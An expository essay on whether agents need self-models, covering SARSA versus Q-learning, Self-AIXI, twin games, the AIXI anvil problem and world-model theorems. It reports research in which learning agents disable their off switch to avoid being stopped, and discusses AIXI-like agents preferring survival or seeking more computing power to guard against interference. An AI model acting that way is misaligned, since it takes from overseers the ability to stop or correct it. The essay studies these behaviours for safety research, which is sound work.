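Suppose the agent steps down onto an edge square that is ten moves from the goal. From there, the best possible total is −10 if it goes right, −12 if it goes up or left, and −113 if it steps off the cliff. Q-learning values the step at −1 − 10 = −11. But an agent that moves at random 10% of the time makes the best move 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. The step is then worth −13.7 on average, even if the agent plays perfectly afterwards.

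The agent has about a 22% chance of falling off on one trip along the edge, which is far too risky when the route saves only four moves. SARSA therefore learns the longer route, while Q-learning learns the edge route and keeps falling off. In Sutton and Barto's results, SARSA earned more reward during training. Zhong, in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, also found that SARSA took extra steps to keep away from the edge.

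SARSA's advantage lasts only while the agent still makes random moves. If those moves gradually stop, the edge route becomes the better one, and SARSA can learn it too. According to lecture slides by Peter Stone, SARSA's convergence depends on the agent settling on the moves it rates best, whereas Q-learning requires only that the agent keep trying every move and adjust its estimates at a suitable rate.

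SARSA's values are a self-model in the broad sense, because they include the average effect of the agent's own random moves. This is a simple form of self-prediction, but it involves no self-concept. If the grid were icy and the agent sometimes slid sideways, SARSA could learn the same values without making any random moves. Q-learning would also avoid the edge on ice, because it averages over the possible outcomes of each move, although it assumes that the agent will always choose the best action.

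### Whisky and gold

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed a test in which an action changes how the agent behaves later. The agent gets 50 points for reaching some gold and loses 1 point per move. On the way it can gain 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky, but from then on 90% of its moves are random. A drunk agent that tries to go right in an open space moves right 32.5% of the time and left 22.5%, so it advances about one square every ten moves.

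Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, drank the whisky. When the researchers replaced its update rule with SARSA's, it learned to walk around the flask. The agent could see whether it had drunk the whisky, but the Q-learning version valued the drunk state as if it could still walk straight to the gold.

Leike and colleagues explained the difference by noting that SARSA evaluates the policy the agent is following, meaning its rule for picking an action in each situation, while Q-learning evaluates the best policy it could follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this doesn't fully explain the results. On a smaller grid, they tested "virtual" SARSA, which updates its values using the move its policy selects, and "empirical" SARSA, which uses the move that actually happens. They also tested an evolution strategy, which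 varies whole policies and favours those that earn more reward.

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Drinks the whisky? | Disables its off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best next move | Yes | No |
| Virtual SARSA | Next move its policy selects | Yes | No |
| Empirical SARSA | Next move that actually happens | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward of each policy | No | Yes |

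The evolution strategy learned to avoid the whisky because policies that drank it earned less. It did not estimate the value of any move or predict a later one. An agent can therefore act as though it foresees its own behaviour when only the training process has taken that behaviour into account. Learning this way is usually harder, because the method uses only the final score from the environment.

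The last column comes from a second test, in which a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. The two algorithms that avoided the whisky also disabled the switch, since being stopped would reduce their reward, much as being drunk would. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the desired behaviour in both tests by choosing what counts as part of the world. If the designer treats the whisky's effect as part of the world, like ice on the floor, Q-learning will avoid the whisky and still leave the switch alone.

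Researchers have since adapted the whisky test for agents built on language models. A language model might avoid whisky because it has read about drunkenness, without learning anything about its own behaviour. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) prevents this by calling the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and not mentioning its effect on the agent's moves.

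### Professor Procrastinate

People face a similar problem when they know they are unreliable. In a 1986 paper by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. The best outcome is for him to accept and write the review. He is able to do this, but if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. If he declines, someone else will write a slightly worse review. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, accepting and not writing is worth 0, and declining is worth 6.

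Actualists think he should decline, because what he would actually do counts. Possibilists think he should accept, because he could accept and write the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a case close to the whisky test, in which a guest could accept an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but would in fact get drunk and ruin it.

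Actualism seems to give Procrastinate two incompatible duties, one to decline the review and the other to accept and write it. Jackson and Pargetter agree that he has both duties but reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. His reason for declining is that he wouldn't write the review, and if he accepted and wrote it, that reason would disappear. A possibilist can still object that actualism excuses him from a duty because he is lazy.

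That objection is about what he owes other people. If the only question is which answer will lead to the better result, and he really won't write the review, declining is worth 6 and accepting is worth 0. Q-learning evaluates an action as a possibilist would, by assuming the agent will choose the best actions afterward. SARSA evaluates it as an actualist would, by using the choices the agent actually makes, so it does better when the agent really does make mistakes.

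Procrastinate may not be certain what he will do. *Probabilism* defends a third position for people who think the future is open, using probabilities in place of facts about what someone would freely do. If Procrastinate has a probability *p* of writing the review, accepting is worth 10*p*, so he should accept if *p* is above 60%. He might also raise *p*, for example by promising the editor £500 if he misses the deadline. A planner that assumes it will always follow through would see no point in the promise.

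### Predicting a choice while making it

Procrastinate is predicting what he will do after he has accepted. Some philosophers deny that he can also assign a probability to accepting while he is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory should contain no probabilities for the acts being considered, and Isaac Levi held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction.

One argument for this view is about bets. If Procrastinate thinks he is 30% likely to accept, a ticket that pays £100 if he accepts should be worth £30 to him. But he can make the ticket pay £100 by accepting, so the price he would give for it doesn't measure how likely he thinks he is to accept. Levi's deeper worry was that if Procrastinate is sure he will choose rationally, and knows that declining is best, he must give accepting a probability of zero. It is then hard to see how accepting is still an option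 for him to consider.

Alan Hájek took the opposite side in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016). The betting argument shows that a bet is a bad way to measure this kind of belief, but the belief can still exist. Procrastinate's colleagues can estimate how likely he is to accept, and he has most of the evidence they have. If he had no probability for accepting, it would also be unclear how he could have one for anything that depends on accepting, such as his name appearing in the journal.

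Most planning does not depend on whether Levi and Spohn are right. They object to an agent predicting its present choice, whereas SARSA predicts later ones. The dispute matters for an agent that treats its present choice as evidence about the world.

### Planning one step ahead

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, plans by assuming that it will make the best choice at every later step. It doesn't need a separate forecast of its own behaviour, because a perfect planner's plan already predicts what it will do. But finding that plan requires an exhaustive search through possible futures.

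Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of this search with a learned model of its own policy. It keeps one weighted set of hypotheses about the environment and another about which policy it is following. After each action, it updates the weight of every policy:

new weight = old weight × (probability this policy gave the action) / (average probability across all policies)

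Self-AIXI predicts its next action by averaging the predictions of different policies, weighted by their current weights. Suppose it gives two policies a weight of 0.5 each. The first chooses action A 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, so Self-AIXI predicts A with 70% probability. If it then chooses A, the first policy's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.7, or about 0.64.

Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get from taking each action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. By its own estimates, this choice is at least as good as the behaviour its self-model predicted. The choice then becomes new data for the self-model, so the agent learns to predict its improved behaviour, and its next choice improves on that. AlphaZero's network improves in a similar way by learning to predict the results of its own searches.

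A wrong forecast can lead a planner to a worse choice, as Procrastinate's problem shows. Suppose Self-AIXI receives the same invitation and assigns a 50% probability to writing the review if it accepts. Accepting is then worth 5 and declining 6, so it declines. If it had accepted, it would have compared writing with not writing, and written the review. Declining keeps it from discovering the error in this case, though it might still learn of it from similar choices elsewhere.

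Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, but only under assumptions that rule out persistent failures of this kind. Roughly, the agent must not be much further from optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases. In small experiments with rough approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

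The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers, but Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies that meets this condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs one using reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same devices. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) criticises the original assumptions and adds occasional random actions to prove near-optimality. Random actions would also help in the review case, because the agent would sometimes accept and discover that it does write the review.

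Self-AIXI is some evidence that a planner can use self-prediction in place of a long search. It doesn't show that a planner needs self-prediction, because the standard it has to match is AIXI, which plans without predicting its own choices. Both agents are also uncomputable, so we can't infer from the theory how much computation a real planner would save.

### Playing against a copy

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Like AIXI, it treats itself as outside the world, so it can fail to foresee damage to its own hardware, which is known as the anvil problem. Because of the separation, it also can't use what it learns about its own policy to predict other agents, even exact copies of itself.

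In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google and several universities propose a framework that removes this separation. Its agents form hypotheses about whole "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings. Such an agent predicts its own actions and observations jointly. When it acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, so its action can be evidence about what other agents will do.

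Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the agent's reward.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The agent's choice has no effect on the copy's, so the probability *p* that the copy cooperates is fixed. The expected payoff is 2*p* for cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 point whatever *p* is, so both players defect and get 1 each.

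Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what would probably be true if the agent took it. If the agent cooperates, so does its copy, and the agent gets 2. If it defects, it gets 1, so it should cooperate.

The other player doesn't have to be an exact copy. If it makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q*, the expected payoff under evidential reasoning is 2*q* for cooperating and 3 − 2*q* for defecting, so the agent should cooperate when *q* is above 75%. Meulemans and colleagues measure, in units of information, how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment, which here is the other player. The last column applies their measure to an agent that starts out equally likely to cooperate or defect.

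| Chance of the same choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Information about the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 bits |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 bit |

Self-prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent whose initial beliefs about itself and its environment are independent behaves just like an agent that models the two separately. Self-prediction helps only if the agent believes that other agents resemble it. This belief is often reasonable, such as when several AI agents run on the same underlying model, or when different agents have found similar solutions to the same problem.

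An agent with such beliefs can also predict what others will do in situations it has never seen them in, by considering what it would do itself. Its predictions are at least as good on average as they would be if it ignored its resemblance to the others, when each universe it considers is weighted by how likely it thinks that universe is. They may be worse in a particular universe if the other agents are less like it than it expected.

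### What the twins need to know

The argument for cooperation depends on evidential reasoning, which causal decision theorists reject. They object that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Suppose a gene causes both a love of chess and migraines. Giving up chess might be evidence that you lack the gene, but it won't prevent a migraine. Similarly, an agent's cooperation is evidence that its copy will cooperate, but it doesn't change what the copy does.

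Evidential theorists can reply that pairs who reason evidentially get 2 each, while pairs who reason causally get only 1 each. Causal theorists answer that a player whose copy defects would get 0 by cooperating, so defecting was still the better choice.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for building their agents on evidential reasoning. It makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it fits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and can't easily calculate the effects of an intervention. These are reasons to study evidential agents, but they don't refute the causal theorist, because an agent could have the same joint model of itself and its copy, correctly predict that both will defect, and still defect.

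The framework also faces a version of Levi's worry. To evaluate cooperation, the agent must estimate what the copy will do given that the agent cooperates. If the agent is certain that it will defect, it gives cooperation a probability of zero, and calculating the estimate means dividing zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent to give every possible sequence of actions and observations a nonzero probability. Their agent needs probabilities for its present options, which Spohn's principle forbids, and can never be completely certain which option it will choose.

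Yet the ideal version of the agent plans without using its forecast of its own behaviour. It learns about the world from its actions, then searches for the best policy as AIXI does. Only versions that plan a limited number of steps ahead use the forecast, to estimate what will happen after those steps.

Agents that play the same game many times could learn that their choices tend to match without identifying anything in the world as themselves. But suppose an agent plays only one round and learns beforehand that its opponent runs a program called X. It can conclude that the opponent is its copy only if it knows that it runs X too, which requires a self-concept.

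## What does an agent lose if its world model leaves it out?

An agent could know everything about program X except that it is itself running X. Its world model would be good but would leave the agent out. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, has this gap by design, and its formula shows exactly where the gap is.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI interacts with a world in steps. At each step it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice at step *k* of a life of *m* steps in one line:

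aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The square brackets show what each symbol ranges over, and the formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the world. It runs on the machine U, takes AIXI's actions as input, and produces observations and rewards. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight. For every possible future, AIXI adds up the weights of the programs that fit everything it has seen so far and would go on to produce that future, and multiplies the sum by the total reward in that future. Then it works back from the last step to the present, averaging over what the world might do (the Σ signs) and choosing its own best option at each step (the max signs).

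Suppose AIXI has only ever pressed the left of two buttons, which gives 1 point. Two programs fit this history, a 10-bit one in which the right button gives nothing and a 12-bit one in which it gives 3 points. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. On its last step, it presses left for 1 point, since the right button's expected value is only 0.6. With three steps to go, it tries the right button once and then sticks with whichever is better. The expected total is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 points, compared with 3 for pressing left every time. AIXI therefore experiments whenever it expects the information to increase its total points.

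### Where the agent drops out

Because of the max signs, AIXI plans as if it will still be there to pick the best action at every later step, whatever has happened. A program *q* can describe a fire or a flood, but only as changes in AIXI's observations and rewards. Under this assumption, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI can adapt its actions to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

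Researchers call such an agent Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind could exist without the body. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is embedded in her world. Alexei has a screen, a controller and a mind large enough to hold every game he might be playing. Emmy has no sharply defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it. She can also think about and improve herself.

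AIXI also can't appear in its own hypotheses, because they cover only worlds that a computer could simulate, at least approximately, and no computer can run AIXI exactly. Meulemans and colleagues point out that proofs about how well AIXI learns assume that the true world is among its hypotheses. Those proofs don't apply if the world contains another AIXI. Researchers have used reflective oracles to build a version that avoids this problem.

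### The anvil

Suppose AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot, and the robot's arm can reach an anvil. AIXI has to estimate what would happen if it dropped the anvil on the computer. It may have learned a lot of physics, including that a falling anvil can destroy a computer. Its best hypothesis might simulate the whole room, including that computer, and use the simulated camera's output to predict AIXI's observations.

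But the simulation also takes each of AIXI's actions as input, as a video game takes button presses, and passes it to the simulated arm. Crushing the simulated computer doesn't stop the actions from arriving, because they never came from that computer. AIXI therefore expects to go on choosing after the computer is crushed. If it sees some chance of a reward in dropping the anvil, and losing the computer seems harmless, it may drop the anvil to find out, just as it tried the right button.

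In the discussion of *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, an online essay by Nate Soares, one reader argued that AIXI can learn about its own hardware, but then identified the same gap. No matter how accurate the simulation is, events in the simulated room can affect what the camera picks up, but their effects never pass through the computer to the next action.

This argument shows only that AIXI might drop the anvil. Its hypotheses can include one in which its actions reach the arm through wires in the computer, so crushing the computer would disable the arm. An AIXI that had learned this would have a good reason to leave the computer alone. It would need a model of the computer, but it wouldn't need to know that the computer was itself.

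### Souls, pain and teachers

Hutter has told Wyeth in conversation that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people believed for centuries that they had non-physical souls and mostly got along fine.

Believers in souls had protections that AIXI lacks. Pain teaches children to avoid injuries long before they understand what an injury could do to them, and people born unable to feel pain often hurt themselves badly. Believers in souls had also seen other people die and expected to die too. Designers could give AIXI a substitute for pain by lowering its reward whenever the robot it controls came close to damage. AIXI could learn from this signal before it understood what the signal meant.

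Others reply that the anvil problem has little to do with self-knowledge. Any learner is in danger in a world where some mistakes are permanent, and someone who knows he is made of flesh can still eat a poisonous mushroom. Prior knowledge or supervision protects him. Hutter accepts that AIXI would need a teacher at first, because it starts with almost no knowledge of the world and would otherwise run out of battery. He leaves open whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.

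Training could probably cover the common dangers, but AIXI might draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a trainer punishes the robot whenever it approaches a cliff. AIXI may learn that cliffs are bad, or it may notice that the punishment comes from a button under the trainer's hand and conclude that cliffs will be fine once the trainer is gone. Small punishments at the edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. An agent that knew its choices depended on its computer could recognise a new threat to the computer without being trained on it. AIXI can recognise the threat only if it resembles earlier ones, though it is extremely good at spotting resemblances.

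### Death as missing probability

Critics sometimes say that AIXI cannot even consider the possibility that its experience will end. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that it can. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations at some point, for example because they get stuck in an endless loop. The probabilities it gives to all the possible next observations and rewards therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying:

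chance of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of every possible next observation and reward)

If AIXI assigns a 60% probability to a dark image, 30% to a bright one, and none to anything else, the remaining 10% is its chance of death. For an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to a 10% chance of entering a state where its reward is always 0. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it.

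An agent with no self-concept may still try to preserve itself, contrary to what some designers hope. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome because it counts as 0, and an agent that knows how its world works will avoid certain death whenever another option is worth more. But this preference depends on the reward scale. Suppose staying alive would bring 0.3 points at each of ten steps, for a total of 3, while dying brings 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −7, dying is still worth 0, and the agent chooses to die. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change such an agent's choices. It does here because the 0 for death comes from the missing probability and doesn't change with the rewards.

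Martin and colleagues suggest that a preference for death could serve as a safety device, because an agent that had it would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of making itself still more powerful. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

AIXI doesn't know how its world works, so it has to use experience to estimate its risk of death. This goes wrong because it never experiences dying. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, which are identical except that AIXI has a 10% chance of dying at each step under one and no chance under the other. Each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so its probability falls from 50% to about 11% after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. This happens even if the dangerous hypothesis is true, in which case only about one such agent in eight would last 20 steps. Martin and colleagues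 prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero as it survives, whatever the real risk.

The effect is limited to risks that AIXI takes. If jumping off a cliff is fatal and everything else is safe, AIXI gets no evidence about cliffs by avoiding them, so it can remain as wary of them as it was at the start.

A person who has driven home drunk fifty times can correct the same bias by looking at what happened to other drunk drivers, if she counts herself as one of them. AIXI could do something similar with a hypothesis in which its observations end when a certain kind of robot is crushed. But the hypothesis probably needs extra bits to describe that ending, and no observation AIXI survives to make would confirm it.

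Martin and colleagues' result therefore rules out the strongest version of the anvil problem, in which AIXI can't represent the end of its experience at all. It doesn't show whether AIXI would expect an anvil to cause that end, and it doesn't cover damage that leaves the computer running but makes it choose badly.

### Treating tampering as a fact about the world

Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, has proposed a variant of AIXI that can learn about this kind of damage. Suppose engineers put an electrode in AIXI's computer that sometimes changes an action on its way out. Ordinary AIXI remembers the changed actions as its own. If they were bad, it acts well from then on but learns nothing about the electrode.

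Wyeth's variant ignores its actual past actions and instead recomputes from its past observations, step by step, what it would have chosen. What really happened appears only in those observations, such as the camera's view of the arm.

| Step | Electrode | What the formula picks | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Left | Left |
| 2 | On | Left | Right |
| 3 | Off | Right | Right |
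| 4 | On | Right | Left |

Ordinary AIXI remembers going left, right, right and left. Its memory matches the camera every time, so the electrode seems to do nothing. The variant remembers choosing left, left, right and right, which doesn't match the camera whenever the electrode is on. It can learn that the electrode reverses its actions, just as it might learn that ice makes the robot slip.

Wyeth proved that if the tampering follows a computable rule, the variant does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would in a world with the same tampering built into its rules. He expects the variant to avoid the anvil, at least with some help, but did not prove this. Before letting the robot loose, engineers would teach it about the physical world and tamper harmlessly with its computer. The robot would find that its actions go wrong in ways that follow from the computer's physics. The simplest explanation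 would also imply that an anvil dropped on the computer would interfere with its actions permanently and perhaps end its reward forever.

The variant still has no self-concept, because it never represents the computer as what makes its choices. It does need very accurate self-prediction, applied to its own past.

A real program could only approximate this, so if it got a faster computer, it might mistake its earlier, weaker choices for the results of tampering. It might then seek more computing power to protect itself from interference, though Wyeth could not prove this. He also thinks the variant may be unable to infer that it is part of the world just from seeing that computers exist. And it cannot reason from its own existence, as a person might infer from being alive that the universe allows life. He is unsure whether either limit would matter in practice.

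### Putting the actions inside the model

A more direct way to put AIXI into its world is to have it explain its actions and observations together. Most researchers assumed that this would fail. In his online announcement of the paper, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he had found no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, so he investigated the question with Hutter.

Joint AIXI looks for programs that generate the whole history, including its own actions, as a single sequence. Unlike in standard AIXI, the actions don't come from outside the model, and they count as evidence about the world, as in the framework of Meulemans and colleagues.

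A simple test world has two buttons, marked 0 and 1, and the reward equals the number on the button pressed. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an adversary could choose an endless series of presses for which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole run of rewards shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its hypotheses don't have to explain the presses. If a 20-bit program copies the button number into the reward, that program keeps the probability of the run above a fixed level, whatever the presses are.

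The failure disappears for deterministic worlds if joint AIXI rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if it gives 60% to the right reward and 1% to the wrong one, rescaling changes these to about 98% and 2%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version eventually predicts any deterministic world correctly, whatever the actions, as long as the world keeps producing observations. It is not yet known whether it can also learn worlds with some randomness.

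Together, the two results imply that joint AIXI's problem in the button world is the missing probability. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation, the agent keeps suspecting that it is about to die, rather than expecting the wrong reward. Rescaling removes this suspicion by ruling out death in that sense altogether, which is a serious drawback for a robot that a falling anvil could destroy.

The negative result is also limited because it depends on a series of presses that no computer program could produce. When joint AIXI chooses its own actions, it might never produce that series either, and nobody knows how well it would learn.

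*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and defines intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, limits it in time and space, and can modify it. In the paper's most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

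### Repair and improvement

According to Soares, an AIXI-like agent would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code, because it assumes it will keep choosing as it does now. It could still learn to look after its battery, camera and motors, because damage to them changes what it sees or what its actions achieve. Wyeth's variant should also learn to protect its processor. In each case, the agent needs only a model of the machine and evidence that its rewards depend on that machine. A maintenance program could keep a room of computers cool, including the one it runs on, without knowing which one that was. Without evidence that its rewards depended on a particular computer, it would need a self-concept to work out that this computer mattered more to its plans than the others.

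An agent has a harder time improving itself if its world model leaves it out. In a game Soares describes in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another agent, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it inspects Rob's memory and finds a short program there that commits Rob to dropping his cargo. A tiny program written for this game can win it, but AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, never can. AIXItl controls only the part of Rob's memory that holds the next action, so it can't rewrite the rest, however long it trains.

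One reader proposed a fix in which each of AIXItl's actions is a whole program for Rob to run, and a backup restores AIXItl afterwards. AIXItl could then learn that a certain program earns $100 without representing that the program temporarily replaces it. The fix shows that the failure comes from how Soares connected AIXItl to the robot, and that AIXItl doesn't need a self-concept to win. However, AIXItl would not know that its survival depended on the backup.

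Designing a better version of program X doesn't require knowing that you are X, since an engineer could do the same job. But an agent needs a reason to do it, and AIXI assumes its later choices will already be the best possible. An agent that knew it ran X could infer that improving X would improve its own later decisions. An agent could also learn this by trial and error, or a designer could reward it for improving X. Demski and Garrabrant add that a self-improving agent has to make sure its changes don't alter its goals. This is difficult even with a self-concept, because the agent would have to judge a successor more intelligent than itself.

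### Limits, copies and predictors

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats an embedded agent as an algorithm that a larger computation simulates. Such an agent can't hold a complete model of its world, and its own thinking is one of the events in that world.

In another of Soares's games, Rob and Omega get 2 points each if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which heats him up. Omega can measure the heat and refuses to cooperate if Rob gets hot, in which case each gets 1. Rob should therefore avoid thinking hard. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs at every step, so it always gets hot and gets 1. Learning that a certain machine heats up when it works hard wouldn't help, because AIXItl can't think less. Rob needs to control his own computing and predict how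 much heat it will produce. This takes self-monitoring and self-prediction, which he could learn from his scores without a self-concept.

An agent clearly needs a self-concept only when it is copied or predicted, and not always then. If thieves can predict the route of delivery robots that run program X, a robot that has been robbed ten times can learn to take another route without knowing that it runs X. But to avoid the first robbery after reading a warning about X, it has to recognise that it runs X. An agent that faces its twin for a single round likewise has to recognise that they both run the same program.

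## Is there a proof that capable agents must model themselves?

The twins and the delivery robots show that some agents need a self-concept in some situations, but only a proof could show that every capable agent needs a self-model. Several theorems resemble such a proof, but most concern an agent's model of its surroundings, and "model" means something different in each.

### The good regulator theorem

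The oldest candidate for such a proof is the good regulator theorem, which Graziano and others cite in support of the attention schema. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state varies, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. They count a regulator as successful if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest such regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

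Suppose a regulator sometimes opens a valve and sometimes closes it when the pressure in a tank is high. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator isn't the best possible, because always choosing the response with the more common outcome would make outcomes more predictable. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the randomness achieves nothing, and a simpler regulator would stick to one response. The best simple regulator's responses are therefore a function of the system's states. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, and accept that an equally successful but unnecessarily complex regulator may not be one.

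The standard criticism is that the theorem's definition of a model includes functions that give the same response to every state. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on ground sloped so that every putt goes in. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. That angle counts as a model of the hole's location, although it would be the same wherever the hole was. The theorem's definition of success is also strange, because it requires only that outcomes be predictable, and an outcome that is always bad is perfectly predictable.

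*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay, adds conditions under which a regulator needs a real model of the system it regulates. Suppose an agent inspects a machine in the morning and learns only in the afternoon which of many possible decisions it has to make about it. The agent stores as little information as it can while still deciding optimally. If every difference in the probabilities of the machine's possible faults would change the best choice in at least one of those decisions, the agent has to store those probabilities. They are a model of the machine. They would be a self-model only if the system being modeled were part of the agent, such as its attention, and the same demanding conditions held.

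Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers agents regulating themselves. Whenever an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that change consistently with what it senses. These beliefs are about the agent's environment, not the internal states that carry them, even when the agent is an animal regulating its own body temperature. The model can also be trivial, as with a doorstop, which can be interpreted as having a single belief that never changes.

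### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a much stronger result. Their agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change.

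Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 70%, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points.

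The proof works by having the agent choose between bets. Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time. A robot must press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times, shutting it again whenever it opens. With the left button, the robot succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. With the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Best button |
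|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left when *r* reaches 7. From this switch alone, an observer can work out that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes and a switch at 70, the range narrows to between about 69.4% and 70.4%. The robot's choices therefore encode an estimate of the probability, even if its designers never gave it a world model.

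Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent can also do well while knowing little about very rare events. Still, the result seems fairly robust. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

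An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need such a model. If pushing opens the door 70% of the time and kicking opens it 40% of the time, the agent only needs to know that pushing works better. It would behave identically if the figures were 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices can't be used to usefully narrow down the probabilities.

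The theorem requires an agent to have many different goals as well as look far ahead. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), a policy that is optimal for a single reward doesn't contain full information about the environment. The theorem therefore applies less clearly to a specialist like AlphaZero than to a general-purpose robot.

### Random choices and hidden states

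*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The proof needs this limit because a robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

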